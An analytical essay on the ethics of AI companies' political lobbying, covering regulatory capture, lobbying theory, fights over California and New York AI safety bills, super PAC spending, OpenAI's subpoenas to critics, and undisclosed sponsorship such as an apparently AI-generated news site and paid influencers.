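Critics of corporate lobbying often warn of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that legislators write without any help from industry is an ordinary policy failure rather than capture. A rule that benefits the public isn't capture either, even if a company lobbied hard for it and profits from it.

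In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established firms seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Most people who talk about capture in AI still mean this. But an industry can also capture policy by getting weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, lax enforcement or no rules at all. Someone who uses only Stigler's version will suspect companies that ask for regulation but not those that oppose it. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that stand to gain if people believe them. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz.

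Both conditions are hard to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Nearly all mentioned preventing harm, but some added innovation, competitiveness or the empowerment of communities. A rule that delays new models by three months may look like a success to someone who cares most about preventing harm, but like capture to someone who cares most about innovation and notices that the largest developer asked for it. A rule that matches a company's wishes also doesn't prove that the company caused it, since legislators may have wanted it anyway.

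There are general reasons to expect capture in AI. Like Friedman, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the political advantage that concentrated industries have over the general public, which is greater where technology moves fast and companies know more than regulators. It warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from technology may expose it to capture. These reasons make capture more likely, but they cannot show that an industry captured any particular law.

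Capture also describes a policy rather than anyone's conduct, so judging lobbying requires some further standard. A company may argue honestly for a rule that it wrongly believes will help the public, and succeed. A company that lies to legislators and fails has behaved worse, even though only the honest company has contributed to a captured rule.

### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, mostly with American experts. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

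| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to status or expertise | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. One expert said that companies like to fight over technical details, where they know far more than congressional staff do. Others described companies arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and reports that governments make it too. A lobbyist who makes this argument is persuading legislators rather than pressuring them,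 and they can ask for evidence that the rule would slow American developers enough to matter.

Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They were more afraid of weak rules than of rules that shut out rivals, which came up in only three interviews. One expert doubted that developers were trying to use regulation to keep rivals out, because their products were not yet commercially successful. That was a reasonable view in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have large businesses to protect.

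The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much influence passes through it, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before AI money entered elections on a large scale. Only four experts then considered donations and gifts important, and a fifth expected them to become so.

Outsiders can read public comments, though they cannot observe private meetings. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite comments from the public and consider them before issuing the final version. One worry is that companies with large staffs will overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information). They discarded very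 short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, who cited about 38% fewer than businesses did. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

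Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over regulators' information. They also point out that citing so little evidence fits badly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But citation counts don't measure how good the evidence was or whether it changed a regulator's mind. The business group also includes every kind of company that commented, not just AI developers. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some firms may be leaving the detailed work to them.

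Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use technical safety work to steer governments towards voluntary standards. Their clearest example is evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. In their safety frameworks, developers present these tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yet when governments propose binding rules, the same companies call the science of evaluation "nascent" and ask for more research first. Companies then help to fund that research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

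Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies developed them to avoid regulation. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a company can revise its own framework within weeks when a test proves unreliable, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. But that is an argument only against writing particular tests into law, not against requiring developers by law to test their models, publish their methods and follow their own frameworks. A company that believes its tests are good enough to rely on should find such a law easy to accept.

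### What can be said for lobbying

*Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era* (Néron, 2015) sets out the case for presuming that corporate political activity is legitimate before criticising such activity. The case is that people may form associations to defend their interests, and a company is one of these. Democracies also benefit when many groups compete for influence, because the groups check each other and give legislators information they would otherwise lack. As a senator, John F. Kennedy described lobbyists as "expert technicians" who could explain difficult subjects clearly.

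The argument from expertise is especially strong for AI, because developers know much that legislators do not. A legislator who drafts a reporting rule without consulting developers may set a deadline that nobody can meet. Néron thinks it would be "ludicrous" for governments to write such rules without extensive input from the companies that must follow them. He concludes that companies have a duty to supply expertise when regulators are trying to correct market failures in their industry, so an AI developer that stayed out of politics altogether would also be failing the public.

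The argument is much stronger for informing legislators than for pressuring them. A company can explain how its tests work without funding a super PAC. Its expertise is most useful to legislators when the company also discloses the facts that hurt its case, which a lobbyist has an obvious reason to leave out.

The law professor Eugene Volokh bases his defence on free speech. In Davari's *Interviewing Eugene Volokh*, he argues that people keep their constitutional rights when they speak through an organisation. He also says that anyone who objects that money distorts democracy must apply the objection to unions, nonprofits, newspapers and celebrities as well as to companies. He is right about consistency, and people on both sides of the AI debate ignore the point. But a company that has a right to speak without state interference can still use that right badly.

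Some people also defend lobbying by applying market logic to politics. They argue that companies may pursue their own interests when they lobby, just as they do when they sell things, and that competition will lead to an acceptable outcome. Néron's main argument is a reply to this view.

### Creating or protecting market failures

Néron starts from Heath's market failures approach. His argument runs roughly as follows:

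1. Heath excuses the harshness of competition on the ground that competition under suitable rules benefits people generally.
2. That excuse covers attempts to win under the rules, but not attempts to rewrite the rules in order to win.
3. Lobbying that creates a market failure, or stops the government from correcting one, removes the conditions under which competition benefits people.
4. So a company that lobbies in this way cannot defend itself by pointing to the benefits of competition.

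Néron illustrates the second step with an example from Daniel Finn. Universities in the northern United States once had an advantage at ice hockey because they had natural ice to practise on. Suppose they proposed a rule requiring every team to train outdoors. The rule would bind everyone equally, and the northern universities might have the votes to pass it, but it would be wrong of them to try. Being allowed to play hard against other teams doesn't entitle them to change the rules so that the others cannot compete.

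The argument applies as much to companies that resist rules as to those that seek them. Néron's main case is the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mostly American oil, coal and car companies that fought limits on greenhouse gases and tried to discredit climate scientists. Its members wanted to keep imposing a cost on outsiders without paying for it. He adds that lobbying can do more damage than ordinary misconduct because a single bad rule affects a whole industry. *Markets, Games, and Lobbying* goes further, treating lobbying in general as impermissible, though sometimes excusable, because it routinely produces market failures and companies often intend it to. That seems too sweeping, since it would also condemn a company for asking a legislature to correct a market failure.

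The philosopher Peter Jaworski objects to the way Heath classifies some of these cases. *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens* (Jaworski, 2013) argues that when a company persuades the government to impose a tariff, the market has not failed by itself. The result is a government failure, because officials caused the inefficiency. This distinction affects who is mainly responsible and what needs reform. People often cite market failures as a reason for more government intervention, which would make little sense as a remedy for a tariff the government imposed.

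Jaworski is probably right about the label, but his correction does not help the lobbyist, because he still thinks managers should avoid causing government failures as well as market failures. A company that talks an official into granting a bad exemption shares the blame for it, even though the official bears most of it.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for Néron's argument. A manager may sincerely not know whether a 15-day reporting rule would correct a lack of information or produce thousands of useless reports, and managers tend to resolve such doubts in their employer's favour. The argument is also of little help with political questions that do not concern efficiency. Néron admits that his approach does not explain why Apple and Google's support for same-sex marriage in California in 2008 was permissible, though he thinks it was. In AI, the argument would be hard to apply to a dispute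 over whether police should use a model for surveillance, since a perfectly efficient market might supply the model.

### Unequal influence

Some objections to lobbying apply even if the company wants good policy. Arnold, for example, objects that corporate campaigns deny citizens an equal say. Néron finds a similar ideal of equality in the work of the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls. Rawls calls it the "fair value" of political liberty, meaning that a legal right to take part isn't enough if wealth decides how much each person's participation counts.

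A company's money differs from a citizen's vote in how much pressure it can put on legislators. A voter who threatens to vote against a legislator has only one vote, like everyone else in the district, but a donor can threaten to fund the legislator's opponent with as much money as he has, and can do the same in fifty districts where he doesn't live.

If the argument is correct, it also applies to companies that support regulation. *Influence match* (2024) argues that companies that lobby for climate policy in response to others' obstruction also violate people's claims to equal influence, even where their lobbying makes influence more equal overall. It adds that supportive lobbying in many cases does not cancel out the obstruction. On this view, Anthropic could not justify its political spending merely by pointing to Leading the Future's.

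The last step is debatable. If one company has already made the contest unequal, a second that restores some balance may leave citizens better off than if it had not lobbied, although neither has any special claim to be heard. A sensible compromise is to treat the rival's spending as a partial excuse, which no longer applies once a company spends more than it needs to answer that rival.

Volokh's demand for consistency is the best objection to the equality argument. He pointed Davari to federal figures showing that, in the 2023–2024 election cycle, 1,677 corporate political action committees took in about $390.5 million and 265 labour committees about $402.4 million. These committees operate under contribution limits, so the figures exclude super PACs, where most of the AI money has gone. Even so, they show that companies do not dominate every kind of political money. Davari replies that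 corporate influence is different because companies spend repeatedly on policies that directly affect their value, which makes politicians dependent on them. Volokh compares a large donor to a major customer, whom a business hates to lose but who does not own the business.

Anyone who accepts the equality argument against a super PAC that represents two investors should also object to a single wealthy donor who funds AI safety groups, but people who favour regulation do not always do so. It is still consistent to treat some organisations differently. A union that spends its members' dues, for example, may represent hundreds of thousands of people of modest means.

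*Hidden in plain sight* points out that rich organisations do not always get their way by spending more. This weakens the claim that money controls policy, but not the equality argument, which is about the opportunity to be heard. A legislator's attention is limited, and a company that gets an hour of it has had an opportunity that most of her constituents will never get, even if it then loses the vote.

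### Alzola's argument from equality and consent

Miguel Alzola, a business ethicist at Fordham University, also thinks that corporate political spending is wrong for reasons that have little to do with its social effects. In *Corporate Dystopia* (2013), he argues that the American system for regulating lobbying and campaign finance is inconsistent with the principles of political equality and consent, and that a company that takes advantage of this unfair system helps undermine democracy, both in society and within the company.

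Alzola's appeal to equality overlaps with Dworkin's, but Alzola also appeals to consent and moves the blame from the system to those who use it. Following unfair rules to one's own advantage can be a way of taking part in the unfairness, as when a landowner legally used a property qualification to keep his tenants from voting. So it may not be enough for a company to say that it merely follows rules made by Congress and the Supreme Court.

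Company managers can spend shareholders' money on politics without their consent. Social Science Space's *The Ethics of Corporate Political Spending* (2013) quotes campaigners who complained that the largest American public companies could do this without their owners' knowledge. For AI developers, the problem varies by case. Someone whose pension fund holds Meta shares has no practical say in Meta's politics. Anthropic has fewer, better-informed investors, and it announced its gift to Public First Action. Greg Brockman needs no shareholder's consent when he gives his own money.

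The main objection is that one company's restraint would not make the system fairer. If OpenAI stopped lobbying, Meta and Google would continue, and legislators would hear from fewer companies without hearing from more citizens. Alzola can answer that joining in is wrong whatever the consequences. But that makes it hard to distinguish a $10 million campaign against a legislator from a two-page letter warning her of an error in her bill, since both use the same unfair system. Alzola therefore needs to explain why some lobbying is worse than other lobbying, and the obvious basis is the difference between informing legislators and pressuring them.

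### Opposing a badly drafted bill

A company that opposes a bill because the bill is bad does nothing wrong. But this motive is hard to verify, because a company that dislikes all regulation will also say it objects only to the drafting.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows both possibilities. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the bill as a narrow set of documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies, and criticizes much of the industry for fighting even this after persuading the government to follow the industry's expertise. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mainly that such rules should come from the federal government. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models. Yew and Judge report that Anthropic argued the science was too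 young for lawmakers to "legislate too prescriptively, too early". After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

None of these positions was wrong in itself. A company that objects honestly identifies a particular defect, proposes wording to fix it and drops the objection once legislators adopt the fix. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern fairly well, though critics thought the changes it sought would weaken the bill. OpenAI's argument for federal rules is respectable as long as the company also works to get them. If it opposes state bills because they are not federal and then opposes federal bills as too strict, legislators may reasonably conclude that it wants no binding rules.

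Under the market-failure argument, a company may therefore oppose a bill that would correct a real problem badly, but it may not use flaws in the drafting as a pretext for leaving the problem alone. The equality argument gives less reason to object to such opposition, provided the company makes its case openly, for example in a public letter that legislators and rival groups can answer. They have no such chance when a chief executive makes the case over a private dinner. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that does this misleads the public about its position even if everything it tells legislators is true.

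### Backing a rule that rivals cannot afford

Suppose a large developer asks for a law that requires an outside audit before every major release, at a cost of $20 million. If the developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and makes one major release a year, the audit costs it 0.2% of its revenue. The law treats a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million the same way, but one audit would cost the start-up 40% of its revenue.

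The law may be justified despite the start-up's difficulty. If the start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the public needs the audit regardless of who trained the model, just as small drug companies must still run clinical trials. But if the model is far too weak to cause the harm that the auditors look for, the audit adds almost nothing to safety and mainly protects the large developer from a competitor. Under the market-failure argument, lobbying for the law would be acceptable in the first case and wrong in the second.

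In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Anthropic had recently endorsed SB 53, the California safety law that succeeded SB 1047. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Small start-ups are therefore largely exempt, which weakens the simplest form of the accusation. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought barriers to entry hardly mattered for advanced AI, since a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can pay for compliance.

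Another of the experts suggested a subtler version of the accusation, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic, for example, already had a safety framework when California made large developers publish one. If the required practices protect the public, however, this looks more like a company asking others to meet a standard it has already met than like regulatory capture. The public has reason to be suspicious when the company also asks for detailed requirements that match its own procedures but do nothing for safety, such as a particular reporting format or an audit by a firm it already employs.

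The equality argument still partly applies even when the rule is good. A large developer can draft the statute, pay for the study that supports it and attend every hearing, while a start-up may learn of the rule only after it has passed. The developer could reduce this unfairness by telling legislators what compliance would cost both itself and smaller firms. It is well placed to supply that information but has a strong incentive to leave it out.

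### Campaigning against a bill's author

Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores after he co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Legislators have no right to an unopposed election because they wrote a bill, and election spending of this kind can work by persuasion. If ads tell voters what a legislator's bill would do and why it is a mistake, voters can decide for themselves, and Volokh's defence of political speech is at its strongest.

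The spending can also put pressure on legislators who are not running in that district. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would oppose candidates who wanted to hold back American technology. According to the expert, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. After a multimillion-dollar campaign against the author of one bill, a legislator in another state may drop her own bill because she fears being the next target, even though no one has persuaded her that the bill is bad. She then makes a worse decision for her constituents, who may never know the bill existed.

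The campaign is wrong under the market-failure argument if the donors want to stop governments from correcting real failures, such as outsiders' lack of information about dangerous models. The donors would reply that state laws like New York's are government failures, which will slow innovation and create conflicting rules across states. They may believe this, and they may be right about some laws. Since that dispute is hard to settle, the equality argument is a better guide here. Under that argument, a few investors should not decide how politically risky it is for a legislator to take up a subject, whether or not they are right about it.

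But it also applies to Public First's spending in support of Bores. Matching the money spent against him might have been excusable, since voters would otherwise have heard far more from one side, but Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Supporting a candidate is less threatening than attacking one, but it also shows legislators that pleasing a wealthy AI company may bring them millions of dollars' worth of help. Alzola's complaint about using an unfair system applies to both networks, although his point about consent has less force where donors gave their own money.

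### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also pressure its critics. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised the company. NBC News counted at least seven recipients.

One was Encode, a small advocacy group that campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to deliver a subpoena. The subpoena covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and it arrived while the legislature was still considering the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. The Midas Project also received a subpoena, and Tyler Johnston,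 who runs it, said this had made it harder for the group to get insurance.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different explanation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit, and several groups had begun opposing OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued. He said the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, that deputies often deliver them, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

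Subpoenas are not lobbying in the usual sense, and OpenAI's explanation accounts for part of what it did. A company sued by a billionaire may reasonably ask whether he is paying the groups that support him in court. The public also has an interest in knowing about secret funding of advocacy groups. The explanation is less convincing for the demand for Encode's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Those messages might conceivably have revealed coordination with Musk, but a request for records of his payments and messages would have answered the question more directly.

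The equality argument does not depend on intent, which is hard to prove from outside. OpenAI can pay for lawyers with a tiny fraction of its budget. For a group with a handful of staff, a subpoena may take weeks to answer, and it may make legislators and former employees wary of writing to the group. A company that knows this should limit its demands to what its case needs, even where court rules would allow more. OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for the conversations about the bill.

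## Hidden sponsors and contradictory positions

OpenAI used its subpoenas to ask who was paying its critics. That is a fair question about any political campaign, including those that AI developers and their executives pay for. A legislator who doesn't know who sponsored a message will often misjudge it. She will also misjudge a company's public support for a bill if the company is privately trying to defeat it.

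### How a true message can mislead

Suppose the developer with the flawed model still wants to defeat the 15-day reporting rule. It pays for three letters to the legislator opposing the rule, one each from a parents' group, a nurses' group and a club of small software firms. Every sentence in the letters is true, but none of them mentions that the developer paid.

The legislator will probably treat the letters as three separate judgements. As an invented example, suppose she starts out thinking the rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and that an independent group writes to oppose 60% of bad rules but only 20% of good ones. Each letter then triples the odds that the rule is bad, so three letters raise them to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. But the developer would have paid for the letters whether the rule was good or bad. If the legislator knew that, she would learn nothing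 about the rule from the letters and would still put the probability at 50%.

An argument she can check for herself is equally good whoever pays for it, but she can't easily check what the letters leave out. Knowing the sponsor gives her a better idea of which omissions to look for.

OpenAI objects when other people use its products to help hidden sponsors. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes a campaign that OpenAI attributed to users it believed had links to a Chinese government contractor. The users made comic strips about electricity prices, and accounts that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to legitimate news stories. OpenAI also banned users who promoted a think tank that the company calls the core of a Russian influence operation. One author listed on the think tank's website did not know it was using her name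 until Fortune (2026) contacted her. A hidden foreign government is more worrying than a hidden company, but in both cases the audience cannot take the sponsor's interest into account.

### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if openly admitting the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. A plan that works only in secret, because everyone else would resist it if they knew, probably treats them unjustly. A company can apply this publicity test by considering whether it could still carry out its plan if everyone affected knew about the plan and the reasons for it.

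The three letters fail because, if each began by naming the developer as its sponsor, the legislator would read them as company lobbying, which the developer paid to avoid. The opposite messages about MAGA that Koltai found in ads in Utah and Texas probably fail too, because they would persuade fewer Utah voters if those voters knew that AI super PACs were paying for both, and why.

Passing the test doesn't show that a plan is fair. Kant recognised that someone with enough power doesn't need to hide their plans. A super PAC that threatens to spend $10 million against any legislator who supports a bill easily passes the test, because the threat works best when everyone hears it.

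A well-known weakness of the test is that some fair plans need secrecy. A food inspector, for example, cannot tell restaurants which day she is coming. The usual answer is to apply the test to the general practice instead of the single act. A city can announce that it makes surprise inspections, and they still work. But if companies announced that they often paid for apparently independent letters, legislators would stop trusting such letters.

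Anonymous political speech is harder to judge by this test. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had lost jobs and faced violence. Publicity could have destroyed a just cause, so anyone applying the test should also ask why disclosure would ruin the plan. An engineer who quietly gives $100 to a group that criticises her employer may fear for her job, whereas a large developer that hides behind a parents' group mostly fears that people will discount what it says, as they should.

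### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus, asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. OpenAI had subpoenaed both their groups, so Johnston was not a neutral investigator, but much of his evidence was on the news site, where anyone could check it.

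Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found that Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months with no bylines or named editors, while advertising "independent reporting". An AI-text detector classed 69% of the articles as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested the use of AI, with a button for generating a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The operators published 42 of the articles even though the site's automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had given the site his views, believing that independent journalists produced it.

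Johnston's evidence about who ran the site is weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an expert, and many of its articles suited Novus's clients. One listed client is Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, is one of the two leaders of Leading the Future, as Fortune (2025) reported when the super PAC launched. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and they tended to attack regulation and its supporters. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using Acutus to push its agenda.

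A firm with many clients could have written those articles for any of them, or on its own initiative. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future's reply then confirmed part of the connection. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the super PAC said it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but that a vendor apparently "used it without our knowledge". It said it had dropped the vendor. Nobody has shown that the super PAC's leaders ordered or knew of the vendor's use of Acutus.

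The evidence against OpenAI is much weaker. The company did not answer Landymore's questions, but a spokesperson later told WIRED that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, and had given them no funding or other support. Johnston's evidence does not fully support his headline, which called the network "OpenAI's super PAC".

Landymore's article and Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* both rely on Johnston's findings, so neither independently confirms them. The site probably changed few minds, since Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that it had almost no traffic and published nothing new after the exposure. The site still deceived the people it interviewed, and it could not have called itself independent if it had named its clients.

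### Paid influencers and fake opponents

The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's AI progress threatens Americans. According to Obsolete, Lorenz found out because she received an offer. The agency running the campaign said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, the other leader of Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

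An influencer who takes the money may sincerely worry about China, but her video can still mislead her followers if she doesn't tell them about the payment, because they normally assume that nobody prompted her to share her opinions. A label naming the sponsor would correct that assumption. Labelled advertising often works, so the campaign could probably succeed with a label, and it is hard to argue that it needed secrecy.

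Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". According to Transformer, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple fake accounts of this kind. Pretending to be an opponent is worse than hiding a sponsor, because it also damages the reputation of people who never said such things.

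The admission came about six weeks after Leading the Future blamed a vendor for Acutus. The first case may have been bad luck with one contractor, but it gave the network good reason to ask its other contractors what they were doing in its name.

### A coalition with one funder

OpenAI's involvement is clearer in a California campaign on children's safety. In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced a joint ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure*, 2026). OpenAI was open about its part in the measure, but problems began when the sponsors put it on hold and turned to the legislature.

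A new Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. Some groups did not know how far OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew after learning of its funding, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the act. The IBTimes UK article adds that the coalition's outreach did not disclose OpenAI as its main funder, and that OpenAI was reportedly its only funder. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, according to Futurism.

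Most of these accounts repeat the Standard's reporting, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts would be. But they are consistent, and the withdrawals show that knowing about the company's role mattered to the groups. The groups may well have agreed with all of the priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial", but they were lending their reputations to a company without knowing it.

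On 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that groups advocating on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and should avoid astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous public movement. Two days later, in a policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said it was "proud to support" the coalition's efforts. That was true, but most readers would have taken OpenAI for one supporter among several. OpenAI needed to tell them that it paid for the coalition.

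### What counts as a contradiction

The accusation that a company praises regulation in public and resists it in private is serious, so it needs a strict definition. A company contradicts itself if it publicly supports a policy and privately works against it in the same period.

This definition excludes a change of mind. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because the bill required outside evaluations and incident reporting. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was backing two federal bills that would require AI labs to undergo independent audits. A lot happened in between, and people should be free to change their positions as they learn.

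But a company that changes its mind should say so. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a similar child-safety bill in the session before the ballot measure. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote a letter supporting another California bill on children and chatbots, saying that the bill built on measures the company had "long supported". Perhaps OpenAI had objected only to particular clauses of the earlier bill. If so, it could have explained that in one sentence of the letter.

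The definition also excludes a company that supports a principle but opposes a particular bill. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate panel that government regulation would be critical. That year the company lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models like GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Altman was not talking about the AI Act, so the two positions did not contradict each other under this definition. But a company could exploit the exclusion by praising regulation in general while opposing every bill. After a few years of this, legislators can fairly ask it to name a binding rule it would accept.

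### State laws and federal preemption

The Future of Life Institute compiled the companies' positions in 2025. The table below combines its findings with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's 2026 policy agenda.

| Company | State AI safety laws | Federal preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; in June 2026 supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Supported it in 2025; in June 2026 supported it once a comprehensive federal framework is in place |
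| Anthropic | Sought changes to SB 1047 in 2024, then cautiously favoured it; endorsed SB 53 in 2025 | Opposed it in 2025 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Supported it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Supported it in 2025 |

None of these positions meets the definition of a contradiction, but that is only weak evidence of honesty, because outsiders rarely learn what a company's lobbyists said in private.

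OpenAI supports state laws and also wants Congress to override them. These positions are compatible because it presents the state laws as a model for a federal law that would replace them. It would contradict itself if its lobbyists asked Congress to cancel the state laws without putting anything comparable in their place. Transformer reports that OpenAI also reversed itself within weeks, dropping its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsing the much stronger SB 315, after employees had complained. It took both positions openly, so this counts as a change of mind, whatever the motive.

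Anthropic's public and lobbying positions on preemption matched in 2025. Dario Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the company lobbied against a federal bill that would have imposed it. Its political giving is harder to assess. Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections, but the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action may have used only other donors' money for this. Even then, Anthropic's large gift could have freed that money for elections, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. Anthropic could ask Public First Action to publish how much unrestricted money it received from other donors.

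Google and Meta were open about wanting federal rules to replace state ones. On New York's RAISE Act, though, the opposition came from trade groups. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has Meta as a member and has ties to Google, both wrote to the governor urging a veto. Their position did not contradict what the two companies had said about state laws, but a legislator reading the letters could not tell which members had asked for them.

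A developer would contradict itself if it endorsed the 15-day reporting rule while its dues paid for an association's campaign against the rule. It need not resign from the association, which may represent it well on many other subjects. But it should tell legislators that the association does not speak for it on this rule, and say so as publicly as it endorsed the rule.

### Greg Brockman's gift

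OpenAI supported the RAISE Act in June 2026, while Leading the Future was trying to keep the law's co-author, Alex Bores, out of Congress, partly with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Whether OpenAI contradicted itself depends on whether Brockman's gift was personal. The gift was personal if he used his own money, involved no company staff and did not present it as serving the company.

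The Brockmans did use their own money, but the other two conditions are doubtful. OpenAI says that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was being set up but is not currently involved. According to Obsolete, Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

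Leamer may simply have used the company's name to mean its president, as others in Washington seem to do. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, who wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI directs the super PAC, so the charge that the company contradicted itself fails in the strict sense. But the company had a duty to correct legislators who confused the two, especially because the confusion could make OpenAI's requests harder to refuse. It did so clearly in its statement of 1 June, about nine months after the super PAC launched and shortly after employees had pressed Lehane about it.

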